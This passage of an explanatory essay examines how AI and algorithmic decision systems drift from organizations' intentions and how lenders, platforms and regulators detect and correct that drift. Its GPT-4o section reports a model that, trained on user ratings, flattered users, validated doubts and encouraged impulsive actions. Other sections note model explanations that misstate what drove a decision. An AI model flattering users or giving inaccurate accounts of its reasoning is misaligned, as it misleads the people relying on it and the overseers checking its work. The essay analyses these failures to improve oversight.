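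Such changes don't always happen. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* found that fresh decisions by GPT-4o-mini matched its earlier ones on identical texts in 97.2 percent of cases, and detected no drift. But a customer would have to rerun old cases to know whether a model's decisions had changed. A bank would get little official help with this, since US guidance on banks' models excludes generative AI.

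### Meta's new enforcement systems

Meta (2026) announced in March that over the next few years it would hand more content enforcement to "more advanced AI systems" and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the tools Meta was testing were built on large language models, and that Accenture was one of the firms that had supplied human moderators.

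The new systems are meant to take over repetitive work, such as reviewing graphic content, and areas where offenders keep changing their tactics, such as drug sales and scams. Meta says it will deploy each system only after that system consistently outperforms current methods. People will design, train and evaluate the systems, and make the most complex and serious decisions, such as those about appeals against the loss of an account and reports to the police.

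Meta's early results are encouraging but hard to interpret. In one test, the AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with a mistake rate more than 60 percent lower. Meta doesn't give the original rate, so this could mean a fall from 20 to 8 percent or from 2 to 0.8 percent. The systems also found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, and cut user reports about the most impersonated celebrities by over 80 percent. One of them reduced views of ads with scams and other serious violations by 7 percent. Most of these decisions depend on a fact, such as whether an account belongs to the celebrity. Meta reported no results for bullying or hateful speech, where the decision depends more on how one reads the policy.

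Meta also said that "our Community Standards aren't changing as a part of this shift". As in the birthday example, but on a larger scale, the text stays the same while its interpreter changes. Majumdar and colleagues count about 26,000 words in Meta's moderation policy, nearly nine times as many as in Bluesky's.

Meta's March announcement gives no target for the share of work that AI will do. It doesn't include the figures of 50 and 90 percent automation that have circulated in connection with the company's plans. A 90 percent figure appeared earlier, in May 2025, when NPR reported on internal documents in which Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of its risk assessments. Those are reviews of whether new product features could harm users or their privacy, so the figure does not measure how many posts AI moderates.

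Meta's published precision figures combine the results of old and new systems, so they can't yet show whether the new ones are an improvement. Separate figures for each, on the same sample of posts, would be more informative, especially in the languages Meta has only just begun to cover. Meta says the new systems work in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, whereas its earlier ones covered about 80 languages.

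### Principles for the models themselves

AI developers also write down how they want their models to behave. OpenAI first published its document, the Model Spec, in 2024. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the spec's core is a "chain of command" for conflicting instructions. OpenAI's hard rules come first, and neither businesses that build on its models nor users can override them. Most of the other rules are defaults that businesses and users can change. For example, a model should usually write a mock insult if a user asks for one, despite a default against abuse, but it should not help with a bomb. OpenAI last announced an update in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the update clarified how models should treat false premises and relationships with teenagers, and added a section on being clear about what a model can do.

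Anthropic calls its policy document a constitution and published a new version in January 2026. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses the document directly in training, to create practice material and rank answers, and that the new version replaces many rigid rules with principles and reasons. It keeps a few absolute bans, such as one on helping with biological weapons. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) covers the company's general models, but some specialized models don't fully fit it.

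The two companies write for different readers. OpenAI says that its main audience is people, who can use the text to tell whether a surprising answer was intended. Mor, Abend and colleagues note in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that the primary audience of the 84-page constitution is Claude itself. Explaining the reasons for a rule may help a model in situations the rule's writers didn't foresee, but it also gives the model more room to reach a conclusion they wouldn't have.

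OpenAI openly accepts that its models may not match the Spec at first, because it usually writes the Spec to describe behavior up to three months ahead of its current models. It also acknowledges that training can accidentally teach behavior that contradicts the Spec, and that a model can learn to give the right answers for the wrong reasons and then fail in new situations.

Some gaps are in the written policies themselves. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models more than 300,000 requests that set one reasonable value against another. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wanted a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to the cloud would definitely halve the company's IT costs. Doing what the user asked would conflict with giving the board sound information.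 Most of the models differed substantially in their answers to more than 70,000 of the requests.

Models from different companies may disagree because the companies want different things, so a test of five OpenAI models that share one Spec was more useful. Three models from different companies judged whether each answer complied with the Spec. All five models failed on 0.7 percent of the requests where their answers were similar, and on 9.7 percent of those where their answers differed most. If five quite different answers all break the rules, the rules may not allow any good answer. When the researchers read such cases, they found principles that contradicted each other.

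The judges also disagreed about what the Spec required. Any two gave the same verdict about 70 percent of the time, so some of the failures may depend on which judge was used. Because the requests were deliberately difficult, the percentages don't measure how often ordinary users run into a contradiction. Several of the researchers worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship program and were testing a competitor's document. Still, any organization could use the method on its own policy by giving the policy to several models, collecting the cases where they differ, and having its senior staff decide those cases.

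### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

In April 2025, a training signal led an OpenAI model to act against one of the company's written principles. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), published that February, presented a version of the Model Spec with a section headed "Don't be sycophantic", under which a model should help users instead of flattering them or always agreeing. On April 25, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version praised poor ideas, validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later and explained what had happened in posts on April 29 and May 2.

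OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and reinforcing the ones that score well. For this update, it had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and made other changes, each of which looked helpful when tested separately. OpenAI believed that together the changes weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

Suppose, for example, that an honest answer gets a main score of 8 and a user score of 5, while a flattering one gets 6 and 9. If training adds the user score with a weight of w, the totals are 8 + 5w and 6 + 9w. The honest answer has the higher total when w is below 0.5. Above that, training rewards flattery, even though the main score and the Spec haven't changed.

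Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. But the standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. None of the evaluations used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial was a poor check on the training because both relied on users' approval, so if people tend to prefer flattery, a flattering model will do well in both.

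OpenAI first added instructions to the model's prompt to reduce the flattery, then restored the earlier version of the model. It promised to measure sycophancy before launches, let some users test new models early, and treat behavior problems as a reason to stop a launch even when test results are good. The last promise is probably the most important, because OpenAI could add a test for flattery only once it knew about the problem, and the next problem may also appear first as a tester's vague unease. This information comes from OpenAI's own accounts, which don't include the weights or the test results, so outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed.

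### Letting the model write the explanation

In all these cases, the system drifts from the organization's judgment, which doesn't change. A February 2026 article in The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, argued that an organization's values can also shift as its staff let language models draft their explanations.

A loan officer might turn down a restaurant owner because of a bad feeling about the business plan, then ask a language model to write the rejection letter. The model produces a fluent paragraph about uneven cash flow, and the officer signs it. The next year, a new colleague reads the file and concludes that the lender worries about uneven cash flow. If this happens hundreds of times, the lender may end up with a policy that nobody chose.

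There is fairly good evidence for parts of this process. In a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, about 1,500 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favor one side. Those people argued for that side more often, and their own opinions in a later survey had also moved toward it. There is also evidence that a model's explanations can differ from the reasons behind its decisions. Chance and Chang's definitions changed what models wrote more than what they decided, and in Weller and Barkett's credit test, one model described a cue as highly important but gave it almost no weight. Staff who learn from a model's explanations may therefore learn reasons that had no part in the decision.

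Neumann and colleagues make a related argument about online communities, where volunteers may reword their rules to prevent AI from misreading them, until only rules that a model can apply remain. They describe this as a risk and present no data on how often it happens. They cite research by Hiromu Yakura and colleagues on how language models influence the way people speak, but someone who picks up a model's words does not necessarily adopt its values.

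The claim about organizations therefore remains a plausible guess. The experiment lasted minutes, used a deliberately biased assistant, and tested individuals who had no colleagues or rule book to hold them to an earlier view. No study appears to have followed an organization's decisions for years while its staff used models to write their reasons. A lender could test the claim fairly cheaply by randomly assigning half its officers to write their own reasons before seeing a model's draft, and the other half to start from the draft. A year later, both groups would decide the same set of old applications without help. The claim would have its first direct support if the officers who started from drafts had moved further from their initial decisions, and toward the model's reasons.

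## Detecting divergence and correcting it

Most organizations rely on routine checks, rather than a year-long experiment, to find out whether their judgment is changing. These checks range from counting the kinds of cases that arrive to having people decide a sample of cases again. The easier checks use numbers the organization already collects, but they measure divergence only indirectly.

### The population stability index

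Lenders often monitor their case mix with the population stability index, or PSI. An analyst sorts applicants into bands by score, then compares each band's actual share of applicants today (a) with the share expected from the time of launch (e):

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) · ln(aᵢ/eᵢ)

where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Score band | Expected share | Actual share | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
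| Lowest | 20% | 10% | 0.069 |
| Second | 30% | 25% | 0.009 |
| Third | 30% | 35% | 0.008 |
| Highest | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |

The total is about 0.127. Analysts usually treat a value below 0.1 as stable, a value from 0.1 to 0.25 as a reason to keep watching, and anything higher as a reason to investigate. These thresholds are rules of thumb and don't account for the consequences of a wrong decision.

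In this example the applicants have improved. The index would also be 0.127 if the shares had moved the other way, to 30, 35, 25 and 10 percent, so somebody has to look at the bands as well as the total. Small samples can also raise the index by chance. With ten equal bands and a large sample from launch, it averages about 9/n for n new applicants even if nothing has changed, or 0.15 for a branch with 60 applicants a month.

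A stable index does not show that an algorithm reflects the organization's values. In the earlier example of concept drift, the index would have been zero even though the default rate in the lower band doubled. It would also have been zero for the hospital software, which was faulty from the start, if the same kinds of patients had arrived every year. If a platform's policy staff change their minds about members who quote slurs, the index stays the same because the incoming posts have not changed.

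The index can even miss a change in case mix if the analyst calculates it only for scores. When the share of the lender's applicants who were salaried fell from nine in ten to six in ten, divergence nearly doubled. If the self-employed applicants who replaced them had the same spread of scores, the index would be zero for scores but 0.54 for type of employment. A lender should therefore calculate the index for each important cue.

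### Outcomes, and the loans nobody made

Outcomes analysis would detect the doubled default rate, but only after enough loans had run for two years. It can't detect a badly chosen label like the one in the hospital software, which predicted costs accurately. It also provides no direct evidence about the applicants a lender turned away, so if the software is wrong about everybody who scores below 620, repayment records will never show the error.

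Analysts sometimes fill in the missing outcomes by assuming that rejected applicants would have repaid as often as similar applicants who got loans, but the lender needs to test that assumption. Credit reports offer better evidence because they can show whether a rejected applicant repaid a loan from another lender. However, this evidence covers only people who got a loan elsewhere, possibly on different terms.

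The lender can learn more by approving a few of these applicants at random. Suppose 5,000 people a year score from 580 to 619, and the lender approves 200 of them by lottery. As with the courier's loan, it earns $800 from each borrower who repays and loses $5,000 on each who defaults.

If 20 percent default, the lender loses an average of $360 per loan, or $72,000 in total, and learns that its threshold was sensible. If only 8 percent default, it makes an average of $336 per loan and learns that approving the whole group would earn about $1.7 million a year. It could still reject the group to keep its 5 percent rule, but it would know how much profit it was giving up.

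Defaults also harm borrowers. In the worse case 40 of them default, and at the $8,000 of harm per default assumed earlier, their losses total $320,000, more than four times the lender's. The lender could make the test loans smaller, but smaller loans are easier to repay and so provide weaker evidence about normal-sized ones. The lender also has to select the 200 at random. If loan officers pick them, the results will reflect the officers' skill at picking.

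Courts have the same problem as lenders, because nobody learns whether a person held in jail would have come back for trial. Platforms can check their decisions more easily, since a reviewer can look at a removed post again and decide whether it broke the rules.

### Overrides and appeals

Tracking which cases staff override shows where people close to the cases disagree with the software, often long before the outcomes are known. Suppose loan officers' overrides rise from 2 percent of applications in March to 6 percent in June. If most of the new overrides involve restaurants, the software probably scores restaurants badly, but if most come in the last week of the month, the officers are probably trying to meet a sales target.

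A low override rate is harder to interpret, because officers may agree with the software or may have stopped checking it. To find out which, the lender could reverse the software's recommendation in 50 files where the right answer is clear to senior staff, and hold those files back so that no customer gets a wrong decision. The low rate is reassuring if the officers correct 45 of the 50, but not if they correct only ten.

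Appeals can locate a particular fault, as they did with Meta's cartoon, but they are a poor guide to how common faults are.

### Comparing the weights

An analyst can also use the lens model to estimate the weights behind the software's recent decisions, then compare them with the weights at launch or with those of the organization's staff. This can reveal an undisclosed parameter change like the one alleged at Two Sigma, because such a change may alter the weights even if the approved code stays the same. The analyst needs the inputs and the decisions but not the code.

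The method also works on people. Weller and Barkett cite a 2003 study by Smith, Gilhooly and Walker that compared clinical guidelines on treating depression with how individual practitioners prescribed, and found differences in how they weighted the cues.

The comparison is also useful when the decisions are bad. In Weller and Barkett's credit test, the language models' decisions were about as accurate as guesses, yet the applicants' recorded facts predicted each model's decisions with a score of 0.91 to 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models followed fairly consistent policies that did not match the data, so a check for consistency alone would have missed the problem.

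The weights don't include cues that nobody recorded, and they don't show how cues combine. If a lender forgives a short time in a job only when the applicant has savings, a weighted sum will show moderate weights on both facts but won't include the condition that connects them. Weller and Barkett caution that a different choice of cues could change the measured policy.

### Deciding a sample again

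The most direct check is for the people responsible in the organization to decide a random sample of recent cases themselves. They should do this without seeing the software's decisions, because people tend to go along with an answer they have already seen.

Suppose the lender's senior staff decide 400 files and disagree with the software on 28, or 7 percent. The usual 95 percent margin of error is

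1.96 × √(0.07 × 0.93 / 400) = 0.025

or about 2.5 percentage points. The true rate of disagreement is therefore probably between 4.5 and 9.5 percent.

Some of those 28 disagreements will be the panel's mistakes. To estimate how many, the lender can have a second panel decide the same files. Suppose each panel departs from the lender's considered judgment in a share h of cases, the software does so in a share s, and these errors are independent. The two panels will then disagree on 2h(1 − h) of the cases, and each panel will disagree with the software on s(1 − h) + h(1 − s). If a panel and the software disagree on 7 percent of cases, the estimate of the software's error rate depends heavily on how often the two panels disagree.

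| Two panels disagree on | Each panel's error rate | Software's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of cases | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| 6% of cases | 3.1% | 4.2% |
| 13% of cases | 7.0% | about zero |

In the first row, the lender has a real problem to fix. In the last row, the software's decisions match a panel's more often than the two panels' decisions match each other, and the lender would do better to clarify its policy than to adjust the software. But errors are often not independent. If both panels and the software are biased against freelancers, their decisions about freelancers will match, and the check will miss the bias.

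A simple random sample may also contain too few of the cases that matter most. If one applicant in ten is self-employed, only about 40 of the 400 files will be from self-employed applicants. A disagreement rate of 20 percent among 40 files has a margin of error of about 12 points. If the lender instead samples 200 files from the self-employed and 200 from everyone else, the margin for the self-employed falls to 5.5 points. The lender can then estimate its overall divergence by weighting the two results by each group's share of applications.

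Measuring drift takes more files than measuring divergence once. If disagreement was 5 percent last year and is 7 percent this year, with 400 files reviewed each year, the two-point difference has a margin of error of 3.3 points and could easily be chance. The lender would need to review about 1,100 files a year to be fairly confident of a two-point rise. At twenty minutes per file, that would take 367 hours of senior staff time, compared with 133 hours for 400 files. This is probably why organizations prefer the stability index.

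Repeating some of last year's files helps show what has changed. If the software now gives different answers on them, somebody has changed the system. If the panel gives different answers, either the organization's judgment has changed or the panel is inconsistent. If both give the same answers as before but disagree with each other more often on new files, the cases have changed.

Even this check can miss errors. A panel that reads only the file won't know about facts the file omits, such as the queue outside the restaurant. The panel will also usually miss rare errors, because a fault that affects one application in 2,000 has an 82 percent chance of not appearing in a sample of 400.

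### What US regulators recommend to banks

US bank regulators cover several of these checks in guidance they rewrote in April 2026. The Federal Reserve issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The guidance replaced SR 11-7, the standard since 2011, and a 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering. When it issued *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

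The agencies kept the older guidance's idea of "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. Those experts need the right knowledge, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organization for their objections to have an effect. The employee who found AXA Rosenberg's error evidently lacked the standing to get it fixed.

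The agencies also describe ongoing monitoring, in which a bank checks whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients, data or markets change. They suggest looking at models together as well as individually, since several may rely on the same assumption. They say outcomes analysis helps to evaluate the expert judgment in models that depend heavily on it.

The agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", though they can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices that stem from poor management of models. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. Under the old guidance the figure was $1 billion, according to *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a comparison of the two by the law firm Orrick. Orrick notes that the agencies dropped detailed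 discussions of override analysis, early-warning measures and code verification. They also put less emphasis on keeping the people who validate a model separate from those who build it.

The guidance covers only complex quantitative methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theories. It leaves out simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no such theory behind them. For example, if a bank declines all applicants who have spent less than a year in their job because a former manager liked that rule, the guidance doesn't cover the rule, however many people it turns away. The guidance also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that can take actions on their own), because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving".

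The definition of model risk has a less noticed limit. In the copy of the 2011 guidance published by the FDIC (2024), the agencies warned of adverse consequences "including financial loss". The new definition mentions only adverse financial consequences. If a bank's software rejects freelancers whom its directors would approve, but the bank loses no money as a result, it could have almost no model risk despite a large divergence.

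ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies issue revised risk management model guidance* (2026) reports that Rob Nichols, president of the American Bankers Association, welcomed the change. He said that the old guidance predated generative AI, and that examining AI under it had created uncertainty and hurt banks' ability to innovate. *BPI says SR 11-7 should go; bank model risk chiefs say 'no'* reports that the Bank Policy Institute, a bank trade association, had called for repeal of the 2011 guidance, but that senior model-risk executives at banks disagreed and wanted consistent supervision. Those executives run departments that exist partly because of the old guidance, so they too had an interest in the outcome.

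The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that the old framework suited language models badly but objects that regulators removed it without a replacement. It predicts that examiners will still ask a bank how it tests such systems and who challenges them. It adds that the Government Accountability Office had concluded that the 2011 guidance was legally a rule despite its label. Banks may therefore hesitate to treat the new version as optional.

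The critics have the better case on generative AI. Although some of the old checks, such as examining the theory behind a model's design, suit language models badly, a panel can decide 400 cases again whatever technology the bank uses, and the agencies could at least have recommended that.

The OCC partly filled this gap in November 2026, when it gave its examiners a framework for "Super Intelligence", the federal government's new term for AI (OCC, 2026). The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. Examiners may judge a system by the consequences of a failure and how much authority the bank has given it, instead of by how sophisticated it is. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. That principle is hard to reconcile with the April guidance, which exempts simple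 rules because they are simple.

The framework creates no new expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). In April the agencies had also promised to request public comment on banks' use of AI "in the near future". In July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consulting firm CRA, still described that request as planned.

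State officials and some members of Congress want more supervision. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the umbrella group for state agencies, which oversee about 79 percent of US banks, has published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI. A week later, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) described attorneys general who want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies on agentic AI. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize banks, though those policies concern supervision in general, not only models.

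### Choosing a remedy

Once a check has found a problem, the right remedy depends on its cause.

| What the organization finds | Remedy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The score still ranks cases correctly, but the risk at each score has changed | Recalibrate | Credit scores after pandemic relief |
| The system predicts its label well, but the label is a poor proxy | Change the target | The hospital software that predicted cost |
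| The rule gives a bad answer for a recognizable kind of case | Rewrite the rule | Members who quote a slur to object to it |
| The records lack the facts that should decide the case | Restore human decisions for those cases | Obscure private companies that want credit |
| The reason for having the system no longer holds | Retire the system | A trading signal that rivals have copied |

Recalibration is usually the easiest correction. If borrowers who score 620 now default 8 percent of the time and those who score 650 default 5 percent, the lender can move its threshold to 650. But if self-employed borrowers at 650 default 3 percent of the time and salaried ones 7 percent, the score no longer ranks people correctly, and no single threshold will be right for both groups. Because recalibration is easy, managers may use it even when it doesn't address the problem. Moody's repeatedly adjusted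 its models while keeping its assumption about house prices, and recalibrating the hospital software would only have made it better at predicting cost.

Changing the target or rewriting a rule can create new errors, especially with a language model. In Weller and Barkett's credit test, Grok 4.1 Fast at first rated 37.5 percent of applicants a good risk. After the researchers told it how its decisions differed from the bank's, including that it approved too few people compared with the bank's 70 percent, it rated 99.5 percent a good risk. An organization that has 400 files with a panel's decisions can try a correction on them before it affects customers. It should set some aside for a final test, or it may end up with a rule that fits only those 400.

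Returning decisions to people works best for a limited group of cases, because people have useful knowledge but decide inconsistently. It also requires people who can still do the job, and the Chinese lender had to hire new ones.

Retiring a system is the hardest remedy to choose, because the people who run it can nearly always suggest another adjustment. Zillow closed its home-buying business only after large losses. Deciding in advance what would end a system makes the choice easier. For example, the fund that buys shares after good profit reports could agree to stop if prices begin to adjust fully within a day, because it can measure that change much sooner than a fall in its returns.

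None of these remedies changes decisions already made. A lender that corrects its score still has to contact the people it wrongly declined, just as Meta had to reverse its earlier removals of the cartoon.

### Restoring an intention or changing it

Suppose the lender's panel would approve many freelancers whom the software rejects. If the lender always meant to lend to them, the software has scored them wrongly, and correcting it restores the original intention. If senior staff agreed with the rejections at launch and have since changed their minds, the same correction adopts a new policy.

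The manager responsible for a system can restore it to the agreed policy, provided that someone independent checks the work. A new policy needs approval from whoever is accountable for it, such as a lender's directors, a platform's head of policy or a fund's investment committee. Engineers and sales staff may know the most about what is going wrong, but engineers shouldn't settle a policy dispute simply because they can edit the code, and sales staff may gain from a looser threshold. A supplier also shouldn't decide policy for its customers by updating its model.

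To tell the two apart, the lender needs a record of what it originally wanted. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies say in SR 26-2 that good development generally begins with a clear statement of purpose. The panel's decisions from launch, with the reasons for them, would be even more useful, because a purpose like "lend to people who can and will repay" is too vague to settle most disputes. Without such a record, a manager who lowers the threshold in a slow quarter can call the change recalibration, and nobody can show otherwise.

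People's judgment can also move toward the software's simply because they have worked with it for years. The lender could test for this by giving the same files to experienced loan officers from elsewhere who have never used its score. If its own staff agree with the software and the outsiders don't, habit is a likely explanation, though the staff may also have learned something about the lender's customers that the outsiders don't know.

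The original intention isn't always worth restoring. A bank that once counted foreign-worker status against applicants should not do so again just because its officers intended it at the time. Measuring the weights can show the directors what they would be approving, but they still have to decide whether to approve it.

### Whether algorithms are easier to audit than people

In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argued that discrimination can be easier to detect when an algorithm makes the decision than when a person does. A loan officer who turns down a woman may hide the reason or not know it, and nobody can rerun the officer's decision with one fact changed. With an algorithm, an investigator can examine the label, the inputs and the training data, and submit the same application once as a man's and once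 as a woman's. They said this depends on rules that give investigators access and require organizations to keep the necessary records.

The hospital study, on which Mullainathan also worked, strongly supports their argument. The researchers changed only the label and found that much of the disparity came from using cost as the label. They could not have run the same test on the hospital's doctors by retraining them with a different goal.

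Investigators can also detect discrimination by people, but usually only as an average across many employers. In an experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent about 5,000 invented CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago. CVs with white-sounding names drew about 50 percent more calls than those with Black-sounding names. Each employer received only a few CVs, so the experiment could not show which employers discriminated. An investigator could submit all 5,000 to a single hiring program in an afternoon and test whether that program discriminates.

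Suppose an investigator submits 1,000 loan applications twice, changing only the applicant's sex, and 30 decisions change, 28 of them against women. This is direct evidence that the software bases some decisions on sex. If no decisions change, the software may still use a variable correlated with sex. That is hard to detect if the organization keeps sex out of its data, as the French telecommunications company did.

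Investigators often lack access to an algorithm, as with Bridgewater's believability ratings. Even a bank may not know how its own software works, because suppliers may withhold the code, data or method, as the Federal Reserve and the other agencies acknowledge. An investigator can compare inputs with the resulting decisions without any of these, so permission to run test cases may be more useful than a copy of the code.

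To reconstruct why a lender declined someone two years ago, an investigator needs records of the facts as entered, the software version, the threshold on that day and any override. With a language model, the investigator also needs the exact prompt and a supplier that still offers the old version, because the model's own explanation may be misleading. An audit of the software alone can also miss how people use it, as it would have at the European bank whose officers retyped the facts.

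The argument is therefore convincing for an organization that wants to check itself and for an investigator with legal powers. It is much weaker for a rejected applicant, who can question a loan officer but may not know which software made the decision. Some laws could narrow that gap. Weller and Barkett point out that the European Union's AI Act classes consumer credit scoring as high-risk and requires transparency and human oversight. They also argue that regulators concentrate on accuracy and group differences, although two systems that match on both can weigh the cues very differently.
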